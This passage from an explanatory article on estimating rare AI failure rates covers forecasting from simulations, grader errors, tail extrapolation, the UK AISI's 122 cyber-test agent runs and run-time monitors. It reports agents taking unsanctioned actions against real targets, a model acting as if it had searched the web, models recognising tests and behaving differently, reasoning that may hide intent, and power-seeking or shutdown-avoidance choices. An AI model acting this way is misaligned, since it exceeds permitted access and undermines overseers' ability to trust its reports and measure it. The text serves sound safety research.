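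The largest forecasting error concerned a model that used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the measured rate was 35.2. At a hypothetical volume of 100 million conversations a day, the developer would expect 1,700 cases a day and get 35,200. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools, rather than to changes in what users asked.

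They also acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably not include a failure that occurs once in ten million. By the rule of three, a million independent conversations without a failure give an upper bound of three failures per million, or 300 a day at 100 million conversations a day.

### Errors in automated graders

Nobody can read a million replies, so another language model usually grades them. The grader's mistakes distort the measured failure rate, just as wrong labels would in the yard's test.

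The problem grows as failures become rarer. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the grader flags 90% of harmful replies and 0.1% of harmless ones. A million replies would include about 100 harmful ones, and the grader would flag about 1,090 replies, 90 of them harmful. People could check all the flagged replies and find those 90, but the other ten harmful replies would be among the almost 999,000 that the grader passed.

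Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release. This makes the forecast and measured rates comparable, but a close match between them doesn't show that the grader is right. If the grader always misses some kind of deception, both rates for that kind will be zero. Williams and colleagues add that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow or conceals their intent.

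### Extrapolating to the rarest failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless reply 999 times and a harmful one the next time. The paper calls the chance that a query produces a harmful reply the query's elicitation probability, p. These probabilities show how close the model came to failing, even if every reply in the test was harmless.

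They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, they assume that for the highest scores

log S(ψ) = a · ψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign before b.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values of many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution.

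In an invented test of 1,000 queries, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4 to −2.67 and so on:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
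|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 16% |

Besides the highest probability of a harmful reply to any one query, Jones and colleagues forecast the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful reply across all n queries. If pᵢ is the probability of a harmful reply to query i, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be large even if every pᵢ is small. If 100,000 queries each have a probability of 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

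In their main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer to each query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a standard curve, the log-normal, to all the probabilities instead of the highest ones. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

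| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

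In a second experiment, a model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under different standing instructions. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had raised that probability above 50%.

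### When the extrapolation fails

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they did not test users who adapt to the model's replies. They extrapolated over at most three powers of ten, although they expect that a forecast for billions of queries would need only slightly more. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six powers of ten.

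The forecast can be wrong even if the distribution doesn't change. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that occurs once in 100 million and is likely to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, but a deployment of ten billion will include about 100. If the test includes none, the line fitted to it describes only the other prompts, and the forecast is too low. The forecast is also too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line.

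They tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The score was based on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for 2,050. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only eight times as large.

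By contrast, only 34% of Jones and colleagues' main forecasts of the highest probability were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the method often overestimates because it treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 score. On average that score is rarer, so the fitted line rises too fast. They warn against relying on this overestimate as a safety margin, because its size varies with the model and the test.

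One proposal is to train the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. A version that changed the model very little cut the squared forecast error on toxic prompts to about a third. But training a model to improve its score can make the score a worse measure of safety, so the proposal also includes checking such models with measurements that the training didn't use.

Measuring each query's probability of producing a harmful reply is also difficult. If that probability is 10⁻⁴, 500 replies will contain 0.05 harmful ones on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, drawing replies from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, and reports that 500 samples are then enough. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using estimates from another rare-event method as inputs to Jones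 and colleagues' forecasts. Better inputs would reduce the noise in the forecast, but they can't reveal kinds of queries missing from the test.

### The UK institute's 122 agent runs

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity test 122 times with agents based on seven models. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, agents acted against real targets outside the test in 10 runs, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

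The run is a better unit than the action because one agent's actions are closely connected. Of the 122 runs, 10 (8.2%) had at least one out-of-bounds action, with an exact binomial two-sided 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. Dividing the 19 out-of-bounds actions by 122 runs gives an average of 0.16 per run, which does not measure how often an agent goes out of bounds at all.

That interval assumes independent runs with the same failure probability, and neither condition holds. Some agents found and used material that an agent in an earlier run had left online. The models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. If AISI had divided the runs evenly, each model would have had about 17 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions occurred in at most two runs, so Mythos 5 would have gone out of bounds in at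 least eight of its runs, nearly half, and the 8.2% would not match the rate of any of the seven models.

Multiplying AISI's 8.2% incident rate by the number of agent tasks in ordinary use would give a meaningless result, such as 82,000 incidents per million tasks, because AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off safeguards against misuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that the tasks were almost impossible, which may have pushed the agents toward unusual methods, and that nobody had specifically told them to avoid such actions. According to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026), AISI stressed that the public does not normally use the models under these conditions.

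Measured incident rates depend heavily on the test conditions. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that a review by Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. That is about one in 47,000, a rate nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's. But Anthropic counted cases in which a model broke into a real organisation from a test that should have had no internet connection. Such an incident was impossible in runs where the connection was properly closed, so this isn't a deployment rate either.

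The 8.2% rate could still serve as a baseline for repeating the same test. About 36 independent runs without an unsanctioned action would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 8.2%. However, AISI has since tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026), so a lower rate in the new tests would not show that the models had improved.

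### Behaviour in tests and in real use

AISI could not determine to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test, which matters because a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of the model's work came from tests or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its written reasoning suggested it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

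This result shows that the model can recognise tests, but not that it behaves differently in them. The reasoning it wrote while working gives more direct evidence. It explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% of cases in one group of tests for misaligned behaviour and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The graders also judged that such reasoning had affected its decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations.

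Testing can underestimate or overestimate a model's failure rate. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the measured rate too low. But in one of Anthropic's three incidents, Mythos 5 first concluded correctly that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation and continued. Believing that it is in a simulation could therefore also make a model behave worse.

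Simulated conversations reduce the problem because they begin with real users' messages. On all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of test awareness, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and websites that change. In an experiment with OpenAI's own coding agents, a language model imitated the tools' responses. When this model had the original records, the code and other background, a second model asked to pick out the real record chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

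### Errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability 99%, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 300 steps it is about 5%. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, the agent would need an error rate of at most about one in 950 steps.

In practice, errors at different steps are not independent. As with the yard's misses, clustering changes the chance of avoiding every error but not the average number of errors. Suppose an agent makes no errors on 90% of tasks but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks without an error, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

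An error can also affect later steps. An agent may notice and correct a failed command, so the task can still succeed. If it corrects nine in ten errors before they matter, and the rest are independent, its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But an early mistake can also lead to many later ones. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on earlier changes, and that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

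*ProbGuard* (2025) allows for this by estimating risk from the agent's current state. It uses records of earlier tasks to estimate how likely an agent is to move from each state to the others. It then calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that chance falls below a set level. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of an unsafe action per step in normal operation and a 5% chance after a tool has failed. Over the next ten steps, its risk is 1% if it remains in normal operation and 40% if it remains in the tool-failure state, a difference that the average over all steps would hide.

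For a deployment estimate, counting whole tasks is simpler, as the yard's testers did with whole encounters. Error rates per step are more useful for finding where an agent goes wrong.

### Monitoring a reply as the model writes it

A run-time monitor can check each part of a language model's reply or conversation as it appears, and each time decide whether to raise an alarm or wait. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a simple version in which a second model gives each step a safety score and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold.

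The threshold comes from example conversations with known outcomes. If a threshold flags k of n safe examples, one of their methods requires

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the permitted false-alarm rate

With 99 safe examples and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold may flag at most four of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% on average if the examples come from the same distribution as real use. Attackers can break that condition by changing their wording.

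The limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect unsafe conversations. In the experiments, that depended mainly on the quality of the score:

| What the monitor looked for | Source of the score | Share of unsafe cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions to maths problems, with a false-alarm limit near 30% | A separate model trained to check each step | Over 90% |
| The same | The solving model's own confidence in its words | About 50% |
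| Harmful replies | A model trained on similar examples | Close to 100% |
| Harmful replies to people trying to provoke them | A general safety classifier | Below 80% |

Schirmer and colleagues compared their monitors with a more complex one that accumulates evidence over the steps, much like the sequential test for the yard's weekly counts. On the maths problems, the complex monitor found more of the wrong solutions but found them later. One version of it also exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate when that rate was set at 5% and at 10%.

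As with the yard's run-time check, most alarms may be false. If 100 of a million conversations are unsafe, a monitor that detects 80% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate raises about 50,000 false alarms and 80 correct ones. Automatically blocking every flagged conversation would interrupt about 50,000 harmless ones, and having people review every alarm might take too long to stop the unsafe ones.

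Delay also reduces the benefit. The simple monitors flagged wrong maths solutions after about half of the steps on average. That is early enough to stop a wrong answer from reaching a student, but an agent may already have sent a message or deleted a file by then.
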